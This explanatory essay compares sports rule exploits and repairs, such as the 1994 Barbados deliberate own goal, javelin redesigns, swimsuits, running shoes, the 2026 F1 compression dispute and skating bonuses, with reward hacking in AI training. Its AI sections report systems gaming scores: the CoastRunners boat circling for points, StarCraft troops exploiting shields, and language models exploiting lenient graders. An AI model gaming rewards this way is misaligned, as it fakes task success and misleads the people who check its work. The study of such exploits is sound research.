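# Sports Rule Changes and the Repair of Exploited Metrics in AI Training

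## Measures, exploits and repairs in sport and in AI training

Sports rank competitors by numbers such as points, distances and times. Competitors sometimes improve these numbers in ways the rule-makers never intended, and governing bodies then change the rules. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They train AI systems by scoring their behavior, and the systems often learn to score well without doing the task. A football match between Barbados and Grenada in January 1994 is a complete example from sport, and it illustrates most of the terms used for both fields.

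### Barbados against Grenada, 1994

The match was the last in a three-team qualifying group for the Caribbean Cup. Only the group winner would go on to the finals in Trinidad and Tobago, and goal difference (goals scored minus goals conceded) separated teams level on points. Under a rule the organisers had added, every match had to have a winner, so a tied match went to extra time, where the first goal ended the game and counted as two goals. The economist Liam Lenten explains in *When scoring an own goal is the only way to win* that the rule was supposed to reward teams for winning close matches.

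Kendall and Lenten (2016), in *When Sports Rules Go Awry*, a review of rules that misfired, give the standings before kick-off:

| Team | Points | Goal difference | Goals scored | Goals conceded | Matches left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada | 3 | +2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Puerto Rico | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Barbados | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Barbados therefore had to win by two goals. Grenada had a goal difference of +2 only because the new rule had doubled its extra-time goal in a 1–0 win over Puerto Rico, as shown in the match list in *Shell Caribbean Cup 1994*, from the football statistics archive RSSSF. Had that goal counted once, a one-goal win for Barbados would have left all three teams level on points and goal difference.

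Barbados led 2–0 until the 83rd minute, when Grenada scored. At 2–1, Grenada was going through. Barbados attacked for a few minutes without scoring. In the 87th minute, two of its players, Sealy and Stoute, passed the ball between them and Sealy hit it into his own net, according to Simon Gardiner's book *Sports Law* (2005), which the fact-checking site Snopes quotes. The 2–2 score meant extra time, which gave Barbados up to thirty minutes to score a single goal that would supply the two-goal margin it needed.

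Grenada's players quickly realised that a goal at either end would put them top of the group, because either a 3–2 win or a 3–2 defeat would be enough. They tried to score in either net, while half the Barbadian team defended its own goal and the other half defended Grenada's. Nobody scored until Thorne got the winner for Barbados four minutes into extra time. James Clarkson, Grenada's coach, complained that his players "did not even know which direction to attack".

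FIFA, the world governing body of football, did not punish Barbados, on the grounds that the team was pursuing the best outcome the rules offered. The rule decided five matches in that qualifying competition and backfired in this one, and organisers never used it again. (Kendall and Lenten date the match to 25 January in St George's, Grenada. RSSSF has Grenada playing Puerto Rico that day and Barbados on the 27th, and Gardiner puts the match in Bridgetown, the Barbadian capital, so the later date and the Barbadian venue are probably right.)

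### Exploits, breaches and repairs

A *measure* is the quantity that a contest or a training process scores. Here it was points, with goal difference as the tiebreaker. An *exploit* raises the measure in a way that the rules as written allow but their makers did not intend. Sealy's own goal was an exploit, since it gave up one goal to reach a period in which goals counted double.

A *breach* is an act that the rules already forbid, such as doping or hiding a device in one's equipment. A breach can also benefit whoever commits it. In the 2010 World Cup quarter-final, Luis Suárez of Uruguay used his hand to stop what would certainly have been a Ghanaian goal in the last moments of extra time. The referee sent him off and awarded a penalty, Ghana missed it, and Uruguay won the shoot-out. Kendall and Lenten call the handball totally rational in a way, and it was, but it was still a breach because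 the laws named the offence and set the punishment. Officials who dislike that outcome can increase the punishment, an option they did not have with Barbados, whose players had committed no offence.

A *repair*, or patch, is a change to a rule, reward or benchmark made to close an exploit. Dropping the double goal, for example, was a repair that removed the exploited rule outright.

Officials have sometimes punished an exploit as though it were a breach. In May 1979 the English county cricket side Somerset needed only to avoid a heavy defeat at Worcester to reach the quarter-finals of a one-day competition. Its captain, Brian Rose, declared his side's innings closed after one over, with one run scored. Worcestershire won in ten balls, and the match lasted 18 minutes, including the interval. Rose had checked beforehand with the Test and County Cricket Board that this was legal. Eight days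 later the board's disciplinary committee voted 17 to 1 to expel Somerset for acting against the spirit of the game and bringing it into disrepute. A *spirit clause* is a general rule that lets officials punish conduct no specific rule forbids. Rose's declaration is still an exploit in the sense used here, because the laws of cricket permitted it at the time.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

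In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. People now apply "Goodhart's law" to almost any number that stops being informative once people target it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the name covers several different failures. In its setup, a regulator cares about a goal, G, but can see only a measure, M, and so accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M.

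The regressional variant can arise from noise alone. Suppose M equals G plus random error. Picking the highest scores then selects for luck as well as merit, so the winners' true quality is on average lower than their scores. If merit and luck are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, luck accounts on average for half of any lead over the mean score. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's earlier post on the subject, illustrates this with basketball. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6 feet 3 in the post's example.

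Extremal failures happen when a relation that held over the ordinary range stops holding at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed for, so its readings no longer track storm damage as they did at lower speeds.

In the causal variant, the regulator changes the measure without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise the grades in the register without teaching students anything.

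The adversarial variant involves other people with their own aims. The standard example, which may be legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

Barbados's deliberate own goal is an example of the cobra effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant model as an agent responding to an incentive by changing some cause of the measure that the regulator had assumed was fixed. Own goals are normally accidents, so a committee writing a tie-break rule would be unlikely to consider that a team might score one on purpose. Barbados did so when an own goal could help it reach the finals.

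The variants also differ in how fully they can be repaired. Scrapping the double goal removed the reason to score in one's own net. Regressional error cannot be eliminated in this way because, as Manheim and Garrabrant stress, any inexact measure diverges from its goal at the extremes. A rule-maker can only look for a less noisy measure.

### How training raises a reward

Many AI systems learn by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error with a score. The system acts according to a *policy*, which determines what it does in each situation. A *reward function* turns its behaviour in each attempt into a number, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. The designers' intentions affect what the system learns only through the reward function and the environment in which it practises.

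A language model's attempt is usually a written answer or a piece of code, and a *grader* determines whether it earns credit. The grader may be a program that compares the answer with a key, a set of software tests, or another AI model. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a grader, which developers use to compare AI systems.

GRPO, a widely used method, makes the adjustment by taking each answer's reward, subtracting the average for its group of answers to the same problem and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The result sets how strongly training favours that answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) had a small language model write a group of eight answers to each maths problem. If a fraction q of the group earns credit, each credited answer gets a weight of √(7(1−q)/(8q)), which is about 2.5 for a single success and about 0.5 for each of six successes.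 On a hard problem, a worthless answer that fools the grader may be the only success in its group, in which case training reinforces it strongly. In the paper's main experiments, exploits took hold on hard problems and never on easy ones.

*Reward hacking* is raising a reward or test score in a way that defeats its purpose. The best-known example comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells it in a collection of 26 such stories. In 2016 researchers used the game's score as the reward in an internal benchmark, assuming that a system with a high score would also finish the race. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the trained system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there indefinitely, catching fire and hitting other boats, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players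 without finishing the race.

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two overlapping classes. In the first, the reward is flawed, so the system earns points for the wrong thing. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but a gap in the environment lets the system skip the challenge. Experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II produced both. When researchers rewarded simulated troops for damaging enemy units and their shields, the troops learned to let the shields regenerate and then damage them again. In runs without those extra rewards, the troops ran outside the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought rather well, which raised the reward.

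The type of flaw suggests whether to repair the scoring or the environment, though the distinction is not sharp. The StarCraft team stopped the troops from handing over control by changing the boundary logic. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classified the case as a flawed reward if the team had instead subtracted points for leaving the area.

Sport has both classes too. The double goal was a flaw in the scoring. At the 2012 Olympics, the British cyclist Philip Hindes told an interviewer that he had crashed on purpose after a bad start in the team sprint, because a fall would bring a restart. His team later attributed the remark to his imperfect English. If his first account was right, the clock measured what the organisers wanted, and the flaw was in the restart rule.

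The same problem occurs when language models are trained with far more elaborate graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* compared scores from the weaker AI grader that supplied the reward with scores from a panel of stronger models during training on medical and science questions. The weaker grader's score rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Using a more accurate grader for training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

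It is harder to say how often reward hacking occurs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark (2026)*, which tests models that use software tools, includes a comparison of two closely related systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap (2026)*, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a related model with further reinforcement learning. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one model family. Such rates depend heavily on the tasks and on what the model can access, so they are weak evidence about AI systems in general.

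Lyu and colleagues explain the timing of exploits using *exposure*, the rate at which a policy produces a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the grader accepts it. A policy can learn an exploit only if both rates are above zero. One of their graders accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, but a model can learn to exploit this only if it sometimes writes a lone "{". Of their 36 main training runs, 12 led to exploitation, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The pattern the grader accepted most often came first in only six. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time before it took hold.

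The experiment was partly artificial because the researchers planted such patterns in the model's earlier training. The untouched model almost never produced them, and control runs without the planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

### Three questions and the evidence for them

The first question is how quickly rules are exploited and repaired. *Time to exploit* runs from when a rule takes effect to its first documented exploit, and *time to repair* runs from the first prominent exploit to when the repair takes effect. In the Barbados group, the first match was on 23 January and the own goal came on 27 January, so the time to exploit was a few days.

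A repaired rule can be exploited too. Caribbean organisers could simply abolish their rule, but a governing body that wants to keep its event, and the excitement the rule was meant to create, has to write a new rule, and competitors will study that one as well. If they exploit it and officials repair it again, the result is a *repair chain*. How common such chains are, and whether they end, bears on the remaining question of what developers should expect after they patch a reward or a benchmark.

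Several kinds of evidence help answer different questions about exploits and repairs. Case histories from sport, many of them in Kendall and Lenten's review, can establish dates and the order of events, though people write about rules that failed far more readily than rules that worked. Statistical studies can measure how much a rule change altered behaviour, provided there is a fair comparison with play under the old rule. Mathematical models can prove that a set of rules is *incentive compatible*, meaning that no competitor can ever gain by performing worse, as long as the model's assumptions hold. Training experiments can isolate a repair's effect by training the same AI system with and without it, though usually with small models and simple tasks. The histories of public benchmarks show what happened when many developers pursued the same published score, but nobody can rerun those years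 without the repair for comparison.

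## Equipment rules: javelins, swimsuits, running shoes and racing engines

The effect of a tactical exploit such as Barbados's own goal is hard to measure, because nobody can replay the match without it. With equipment, engineers can test an old and a new javelin, suit or shoe under the same conditions, so laboratory figures exist for several of the gains described here. But equipment is hard to regulate, because officials can check only a few features, such as length, thickness or volume, and manufacturers are free to change the rest.

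### The javelin, 1984 to 1996

Uwe Hohn of East Germany threw the javelin 104.80 metres in Berlin on 20 July 1984. The previous record was 99.72 metres, and nobody had thrown 100 before, according to the IAAF, the athletics federation now called World Athletics. In April 1986 the federation introduced a men's javelin with its centre of gravity further forward. A World Athletics profile of the event gives the shift as four centimetres, but the federation's longer history, *From Held to Hohn and beyond* (2022), gives three.

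The 2022 history attributes the change to disputed landings and rejects the usual explanation that throws were about to outgrow the stadium. Javelins of the 1970s and early 1980s often landed flat and slid, so judges struggled to tell whether the tip had touched the ground first, as a valid throw required, and their decisions led to protests. Discussion of a remedy began in the late 1970s, years before Hohn's throw. The women's event supports this account, because the federation redesigned the women's javelin too, in 1999, even though women threw nowhere near 100 metres. That redesign followed tests that nobody had run in 1984. Fear for spectators probably hastened the men's change, but it was not the whole reason.

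A javelin turns about its centre of gravity, while the air pushes on it as though at a single point, the centre of pressure. When the centre of pressure is behind the centre of gravity, the air lifts the tail and the nose drops. This turning effect equals the sideways force of the air multiplied by the distance between the two points. The redesign moved the centre of gravity forward, which increased that distance, so the nose drops earlier and the javelin loses the long float that used to carry it a few extra metres. Makers could have undone the change by thinning the tail, which would have moved the centre of pressure forward too, but the federation anticipated this and set a minimum thickness for the tail.

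Nordic Sport, a manufacturer, compared the two designs in 1986. The old javelin flew 5.9% further than the new one when fired from a javelin gun, and 8.1% further when thrown by athletes. The gun launches both javelins in the same way, so 5.9% is probably the better estimate of the effect of the design alone. Some of the remaining difference may come from athletes' inexperience with the new javelin. World Athletics elsewhere puts the loss of distance at about 10%. On these figures, Hohn's throw would have gone between 94 and 99 metres with the new javelin.

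The old and new distances were not comparable, so the federation started a new list of records. Its first entry was the best throw made by the end of 1986, 85.74 metres by Klaus Tafelmeier of West Germany, according to Nemeth Javelins' *Klaus Tafelmeier, West Germany*. Nemeth is the company of Miklós Németh, the 1976 Olympic champion, and it played a large part in later events.

From 1990, makers put serrations on the shaft behind the grip, according to European Athletics' *Remember when... Czech Republic's Jan Zelezny threw over 95 metres*. The 1986 rules had fixed the javelin's balance and tail thickness but had not ruled out a rough surface. *Engineering in Sports*, an article from the engineering software company Symscape, attributes the recovered distance to greater drag at the tail. Drag slows a javelin, but drag at the tail also affects the angle at which the shaft meets the air, and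 this effect evidently outweighed the lost speed.

Records followed quickly. On 20 July 1990 Steve Backley of Britain made the first throw beyond 90 metres with the new javelin, taking back the record he had lost to Jan Zelezny of Czechoslovakia less than a week earlier (Los Angeles Times, *Backley's 298-6 Throw Retrieves Javelin Record From Zelezny*). Eleven months later Seppo Räty of Finland threw 96.96 metres.

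The federation then banned rough surfaces. Nemeth Javelins dates the current javelin from 18 November 1991, about 16 months after Backley's throw. The federation also deleted the records set with rough-tailed javelins, which lowered the world record by more than seven metres.

| Date | Thrower | Distance (m) | What became of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 1984 | Hohn | 104.80 | Last record with the old javelin |
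| 21 September 1986 | Tafelmeier | 85.74 | First record with the new javelin |
| 2 July 1990 | Backley | 89.58 | Restored in 1991 |
| 14 July 1990 | Zelezny | 89.66 | Deleted |
| 20 July 1990 | Backley | 90.98 | Deleted |
| 6 May 1991 | Räty | 91.98 | Deleted |
| 2 June 1991 | Räty | 96.96 | Deleted |
| 25 January 1992 | Backley | 91.46 | Accepted |
| July 1992 | Zelezny | 94.74 | Refused |
| 25 May 1996 | Zelezny | 98.48 | Accepted |

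Deleting the records was hard on the throwers, whose javelins had been legal at the time. But keeping them would have left everyone using a smooth javelin trying to beat a record set with better equipment.

The table overstates how much distance rough tails added, since the throwers were also improving. Two months after the ban took effect, Backley threw a legal javelin further than his 1990 record, which he had set with a rough-tailed one.

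In July 1992 Zelezny threw 94.74 metres in Oslo with a new Nemeth model that had a graphite tube around the middle of its shaft. (European Athletics describes the addition as a piece of metal inside the javelin.) The Independent's *Sport in Short* reported that an IAAF technical official and a Finnish coach examined the model, and that the official judged it illegal. The next month, The Independent reported, the federation's council refused to recognise the throw because the javelin did not meet IAAF specifications. The ruling meant that the javelin breached the rules, although its makers had presumably hoped that it was another exploit.

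Zelezny beat Räty's deleted mark in 1996 with a legal javelin, and his 98.48 metres was still the record when World Athletics published its history in 2022. The 1986 change did achieve its main purpose of making javelins land on their tips. Wilf Paish, a coach who had opposed the change, conceded within the year that it favoured good, consistent throwers and made results depend less on the wind and the landing judge.

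### Swimsuits, 2008 to 2010

Swimming's rules had long banned any device that aided speed, buoyancy or endurance, and listed flippers and webbed gloves as examples. FINA, the sport's world federation, did not treat suits as such devices. In February 2008 Speedo launched the LZR Racer, a body-length suit with polyurethane panels and welded seams, and FINA approved it.

Such suits help because their tight, stiff panels squeeze the body into a slimmer shape and stop skin and muscle from rippling. Polyurethane is also smooth and takes up little water. It can trap air too, which makes the swimmer float higher, so less of the body drags through the water.

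In laboratory tests of an earlier generation of suits, Chatard and Wilson (2008), in *Effect of Fastskin Suits on Performance, Drag, and Energy Cost of Swimming*, compared trained swimmers in ordinary suits and in suits covering the legs or the whole body. The larger suits reduced drag on towed swimmers by about 6%, and swimmers wearing them were about 3% faster over distances from 25 to 800 metres. The two figures roughly agree. Drag rises with about the square of speed, so the power needed to overcome it rises with about the cube, and a swimmer of fixed power gains about a third of any percentage cut in drag. A 6% cut should therefore make a swimmer about 2% faster. The rest of the gain could come from better flotation, measurement error, or confidence, since swimmers know which suit they are wearing. A 2% gain is two seconds in a 100-second race, far more than usually separates the medallists.

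Swimmers broke 25 world records at the Beijing Olympics in August 2008, 23 of them in the LZR. Rival companies responded with suits made almost entirely of polyurethane.

FINA first tried limiting the suits. Its Dubai Charter of March 2009 restricted them to a thickness of one millimetre and a buoyancy of one newton (about the weight of 100 grams), and stopped them from covering the neck or arms. Swimmers still set 43 world records in 40 events over eight days at the world championships in Rome that summer. Paul Biedermann of Germany, in an Arena polyurethane suit, beat Michael Phelps in the 200 metres freestyle by 1.22 seconds. Phelps was wearing the LZR, which had been the most sought-after suit a year earlier.

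FINA's congress had voted 168 to 6 for a stronger repair, two days before the pool racing began. From 1 January 2010, suits had to be made of textile. Men's suits could cover only the waist to the knee, and women's the shoulders to the knee. FINA supported the textile requirement with numerical limits, including a minimum rate at which air had to pass through the fabric, a maximum thickness of 0.8 millimetres and a lower limit on buoyancy. Swimmers at the Rome championships therefore knew the suits would soon be illegal and had good reason to use them while they could.

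Unlike the athletics federation in 1991, FINA left the records in place. Nobody set a world record in a 50-metre pool in 2010. The next came on 28 July 2011, when Ryan Lochte of the United States took a tenth of a second off his own record in the 200 metres individual medley. Most of the others fell over the following decade, as training and technique improved, but a few lasted longer. Biedermann's 400 metres record stood until April 2025, when Lukas Märtens beat it by 0.11 seconds. His 200 metres record and the 800 metres record of Zhang Lin of China, also set in Rome, still stood after the world championships of August 2025.

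The durability of those records is a poor measure of how much the suits helped. Each record combines the suit with an exceptional swimmer on an exceptional day, and the records that have lasted longest are the ones in which all three went well. This selection effect is the regressional form of Goodhart's law described in the previous section. The laboratory figure of a few percent is a better guide to how much a suit helped an ordinary competitor.

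### Running shoes, 2016 to 2024

All three medallists in the men's marathon at the 2016 Olympics wore a prototype Nike shoe that the public knew nothing about. Nike began selling a version in 2017 as the Vaporfly 4%. Its thick sole was made of very light, springy foam and had a curved carbon-fibre plate inside. Athletics rules at the time did not limit sole thickness. They prohibited "unfair" assistance without defining it, and shoes were expected to be reasonably available to all.

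The "4%" came from a laboratory study, *A Comparison of the Energetic Cost of Running in Marathon Racing Shoes* (Hoogkamer et al., 2018), in which 18 fast runners ran on a treadmill in the prototype and in two leading racing shoes. The researchers measured the runners' breathing to work out how much energy they used. Runners used about 4% less energy on average in the prototype than in either rival, with individual savings between roughly 2% and 6%. Nike paid for the study and employed some of its authors, but later independent work has also found substantial savings.

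Most of the saving seems to come from the foam. A sole compresses as the foot lands and springs back as the foot lifts off. In a mechanical test, the prototype returned 87% of the energy put into it, against 76% and 66% for the other two shoes. It also compressed about twice as far under the same load, so it stored more energy to return. Foam this soft has to be thick, or the foot would press it flat, so sole thickness became the obvious thing to regulate.

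The plate by itself matters less than many people think. In *Longitudinal Bending Stiffness Does Not Affect Running Economy in Nike Vaporfly Shoes*, Healey and Hoogkamer sawed through the plate in the front of the shoe, which made the shoe much easier to bend. Runners used only about half a percent more energy in the cut shoes, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The plate may still help stabilise the foam, so the experiment does not prove that a shoe without any plate would do as well.

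Hoogkamer and colleagues estimated that a 4% saving of energy would make a runner about 3.4% faster at world-record marathon pace, because air resistance grows with speed. Estimates from actual races are lower for elite runners. *Effect of Advanced Shoe Technology on the Evolution of Road Race Times in Male and Female Elite Runners* (Bermon and colleagues, 2021) found that after the new shoes arrived, the best times of leading women fell by about 2% and those of leading men by about 1%, which is more than a minute in a two-hour marathon. Some of the fastest runners may respond less to the shoes, and race times also depend on weather, pacing and who enters.

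Pressure for a rule peaked in October 2019. Eliud Kipchoge of Kenya ran the marathon distance in under two hours at an unofficial event in Vienna, wearing a shoe that was not on sale. The next day Brigid Kosgei, also of Kenya, took 81 seconds off the women's world record in Chicago. On 31 January 2020 World Athletics limited road shoes to a 40-millimetre sole and one rigid plate. It also required any shoe used in competition from 30 April to have been on open sale for four months.

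Five days after the announcement, Nike presented the Alphafly, a successor to the Vaporfly that was related to Kipchoge's Vienna shoe. It had one plate and a sole 39.5 millimetres thick.

This was only partly a failure. World Athletics had not tried to abolish the new shoes, and the Vaporfly remained legal. The limit stopped soles from getting thicker and gave rival manufacturers a fixed target, and most of them soon produced similar shoes. But the federation had effectively accepted the gain made since 2016 and every record set with it.

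Later in 2020, World Athletics relaxed the availability rule so that athletes could wear approved development shoes at many events before the shoes went on sale. It also tightened the rules for the track, where makers were putting the same foam into spiked shoes, by limiting soles to 20 or 25 millimetres depending on the event. In November 2024 the limit became 20 millimetres for all track events.

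Manufacturers have since worked on features the rules do not limit. In September 2023 Tigst Assefa of Ethiopia took more than two minutes off the women's marathon record in an Adidas shoe with a 39-millimetre heel. The shoe was novel for its weight of 138 grams, far less than that of most rivals. As a rule of thumb, a runner uses about 1% less energy for each 100 grams removed from a shoe, so a lighter shoe can help further without a thicker sole.

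Officials can, however, enforce a fixed number. Derara Hurisa of Ethiopia finished first in the 2021 Vienna marathon in shoes with soles five centimetres thick, and organisers disqualified him the same day. Under the old wording, they would have had to argue about whether the shoes gave him unfair assistance.

### The Formula One engine dispute of 2026

In the javelin, swimming and running cases, the rules left out a feature that turned out to matter. The 2026 Formula One rules covered the right feature but required it to be checked under conditions that do not occur in a race.

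An engine's compression ratio is the volume inside a cylinder when the piston is at the bottom of its stroke, divided by the volume when it is at the top. A higher ratio squeezes the fuel and air more tightly before they burn, which extracts more work from the same fuel. For 2026 the limit fell from 18:1 to 16:1. Audi and Porsche had asked for the lower figure, according to the Motorsport.com article *F1 compression ratio saga*, and the FIA, motor sport's governing body, wanted to attract new manufacturers.

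The 16 October 2025 edition of the FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Regulations* limited each cylinder's geometric compression ratio to 16.0. The same article required officials to measure the ratio at ambient temperature, which is much cooler than a running racing engine.

By December, before any car had raced under the new rules, the press was reporting concern that this wording left a loophole (for example, PlanetF1's *F1 2026 engine 'loophole' claims*). Rivals believed that Mercedes had built an engine that measured 16:1 when cold and ran at a higher ratio when hot. Engines normally lose a little compression as they warm up, as the journalist Jon Noble points out in *F1 moves to ban engine tricks and brings new test forward*.

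Mercedes's method is not public. Noble describes internal components that raise the compression ratio as they heat up. The Motorsport.com article reports a different idea, a small extra chamber in the cylinder head, joined to the cylinder by a hole so narrow that the chamber does not fill when the engine is hot. The chamber would count towards the volume in a cold measurement but contribute little on the track. According to the article, nobody has proved that the engine reaches 18:1, although people in the sport accept that it exceeds 16:1.

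The dispute concerns a difference of about two cubic centimetres per cylinder, less than half a teaspoon. Formula One engines have six cylinders and a total capacity of 1.6 litres, so each piston sweeps out about 267 cubic centimetres. At a compression ratio of 16:1, the space left above the piston at the top of its stroke is 267/15, or 17.8 cubic centimetres, and at 18:1 it is 267/17, or 15.7.

Estimates of the gain differ widely. Noble reports that rivals put it at up to 13 horsepower, worth 0.3 to 0.4 seconds a lap, while Toto Wolff, the head of the Mercedes team, spoke of a couple of horsepower at best. As a rough check, the textbook formula for the efficiency of an idealised petrol engine is 1 − r^(−0.4), where r is the compression ratio. Efficiency rises from 67.0% at 16:1 to 68.5% at 18:1, a relative gain of about 2.3%. Because the rules cap the fuel energy that can flow to the engine,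 extra efficiency is one of the few ways left to gain power. For a combustion engine producing about 540 horsepower, 2.3% is about 12 horsepower. The rivals' figure is plausible if Mercedes got back to 18:1 and lost nothing to friction and heat. If it reached only 16.5:1 or so, Wolff's figure is closer.

The FIA at first defended the rule as written, treating the Mercedes design as an exploit rather than a breach. Motorionline's *2026 Engines, Mercedes and Red Bull are "cold turkey"* reports that the FIA said both the limit and the method of measurement assumed static conditions at room temperature. The FIA official responsible for engines declared the design legal, and every engine that officials checked at the opening race in Australia complied.

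But the repair was under way before that race. In February the FIA proposed to the engine manufacturers a second check, at 130°C, from 1 August (*Formula 1 Power Unit Advisory Committee*). After further talks, the manufacturers and the FIA's World Motor Sport Council unanimously approved a version with an earlier start, under which engines would be checked both hot and cold from 1 June 2026 and only hot from 2027 (FIA, *Amendments to 2026 F1 Regulations*). When the FIA announced this on 28 February, the calendar had seven races before the new test, according to News4JAX's *There's been a change to F1's engine rules* (2026). Mercedes did not vote against the change and maintained that its engine would pass.

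The rewritten article appears in the 28 April edition of the technical rules, the FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026). Besides the hot check, it prohibits from 1 June any component or arrangement of components that is designed to raise the ratio above 16.0 in operation, or that has this effect. This ban may matter more than the hot check. If the Mercedes engine relied on parts that changed shape with heat, warming it to 130°C would reveal the change. But if it relied on a chamber that gas cannot fill in the time available at racing speed, a warm but stationary engine would still have the chamber's full volume and might pass.

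The hot test also seems to have been looser than it sounds. The Motorsport.com article reports an unpublished tolerance that allows up to 16.7:1 at 130°C. In November F1VILÁG's *Véget érhet a Mercedes kettős égésterének története* (2026), a Hungarian report based on the Italian press, added that inspectors had to let the cylinder heads cool before measuring them, to avoid burning themselves, and that they had found nothing abnormal. If that is right, the "hot" test largely reproduced the fault it was meant to fix. But the FIA has not confirmed it, and two days later El Motor punto Net's *No habrá sensor* (2026) contradicted the same report's prediction of a sensor inside the combustion chamber from 2027. Citing the Spanish newspaper Marca, it reported that such a sensor is impossible to install and that measurements will continue unchanged.

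The argument over the Mercedes engine resumed after the team's driver Kimi Antonelli won the 2026 drivers' championship (TheJudge13, *Mercedes cheating claims resurface after Antonelli's championship triumph*, 2026). His championship is poor evidence about the engine. McLaren struggled with the same engine in the early races, apparently because it had not yet mastered managing electrical energy.

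Noble thinks a side effect of the hot-only test planned for 2027 matters more to Mercedes's rivals than the June change. Most engines lose compression as they warm up, so an engine that must measure 16:1 when cold runs below the limit on the track. Without the cold check, manufacturers can build engines that exceed 16:1 when cold and fall to the limit in use, and presumably all of them will. This will no longer be much of an exploit, because the ratio the FIA checks will be closer to the ratio that affects the race.

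### Caps, material bans and changed tests

A cap on one dimension is easy to enforce, and manufacturers know exactly how far they can go. They build to the limit and then look for gains in whatever the cap does not cover. Shoemakers reached 39.5-millimetre soles within a week and moved on to weight. Javelin makers kept to the 1986 limits on balance and tail thickness but changed the surface. A cap is therefore most useful to a governing body that can accept the gain at the limit and mainly wants to stop it from growing.

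Banning a class of material or surface removes many designs at once, including some that nobody has built yet. FINA's caps of March 2009 did not stop the fast suits, but its textile rule did, and no later suit has produced anything like the records set in Rome. However, someone must define the class. The definition of "textile" needed a figure for permeability to air, and manufacturers can design up to that limit as they can with any other. The javelin ban was narrower, covering only rough surfaces, and within months Nemeth had a model with a different addition to the shaft.

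Changing the test keeps the same limit but brings the official measurement closer to the conditions of competition. This suits cases like the Formula One engine, where the rule-makers chose a sensible quantity but measured it at the wrong time. However, measuring a cylinder at 130°C is awkward, and measuring it during a race may be impossible, so some gap between test and use remains for engineers to exploit.

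The ski-jumping affair of March 2025 did not naturally call for any of these responses. A larger or stiffer suit works partly as a wing, so officials measure suits and fit approved ones with microchips to prevent later changes. At the world championships in Trondheim, members of the Norwegian team's staff sewed stiffer thread into suits that officials had already approved. A secretly filmed video exposed them, and officials disqualified two Norwegian jumpers, one of whom had finished second. The staff had broken an existing rule, whereas Räty lost a world record without breaking any, so the remedy was closer inspection and punishment. The ski federation later banned the head coach and two colleagues for 18 months.

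## Judged and sensor-counted scores: figure skating, boxing and taekwondo

No instrument can measure the quality of a skating programme or decide who won a fight, so somebody has to choose what counts and how much. Figure skating, boxing and taekwondo all moved from overall judgement towards counting separate actions, after scandals or persistent complaints about officials. Counting gave each official less power over the result, but competitors also learned exactly which actions scored points.

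### Figure skating: from 6.0 to itemised points

Under skating's old system, each of nine judges gave two marks out of 6.0, one for technique and one for presentation. Each judge's marks were used only to rank the skaters, and the skater ranked first by the most judges won. At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, a Russian pair beat a Canadian pair by five judges to four. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, then said her federation had pressured her to vote for the Russians in return for Russian support for French ice dancers, but she later retracted the claim. The International Skating Union (ISU) suspended her and the president of the French federation for three years, and the Canadians received gold medals too.

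Trading votes already broke the rules, but the ISU went beyond punishment because one dishonest judge could decide a close contest under majority voting. In 2004 it adopted a different system. A technical panel now identifies each jump, spin and step sequence, and a published table gives its base value. Judges grade how well the skater performed each one and also mark broader qualities, such as composition and skating skills, known as programme components. For each element and component, the system drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest.

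This let skaters plan a programme by adding up points. A judge who found a programme lopsided could previously have ranked it below a better-balanced one, but under the new system she could only lower a component mark slightly.

### The bonus for late jumps

Jumps are harder when a skater is tired, so the new system added 10% to the base value of jumps in the second half of the free skate, the longer of a skater's two programmes. The rule-makers wanted skaters to spread their difficult elements evenly. In the 2017–18 season, Alina Zagitova of Russia put all seven of her jumping passes (single jumps or combinations) in the second half and filled the first half with spins and steps.

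Few skaters left all seven jumping passes until late in the program. Hersh, in *Balancing act*, a survey of the season's major competitions, counted the late jumps of the ten best women in the Olympic free skate. Zagitova did seven, three others did five, and the remaining six did four, about as even a split between early and late as seven passes allow. But at the Russian championships, three of the top ten did all seven late.

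Zagitova and her teammate Evgenia Medvedeva tied in the Olympic free skate. The marks in the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2018) show how much each gained from the bonus, and how much each would have gained if it had applied only to the last three passes, a limit the ISU introduced a few months later.

| | Zagitova | Medvedeva |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in the second half | 7 | 5 |
| Base value of those passes before the bonus | 46.10 | 28.30 |
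| Bonus received (10%) | 4.61 | 2.83 |
| Official free-skate score | 156.65 | 156.65 |
| Base value of the last three passes | 13.00 | 17.90 |
| Bonus under the later limit | 1.30 | 1.79 |
| Free-skate score under the later limit | 153.34 | 155.61 |

Zagitova won the gold medal by 1.31 points, the same lead she had after the short programme. In the free skate alone, the bonus gave her 1.78 points more than it gave Medvedeva. Under the later limit, the same jumps would have put Medvedeva 2.27 points ahead in the free skate, and she would have beaten Zagitova overall if the short-programme scores had stayed the same.

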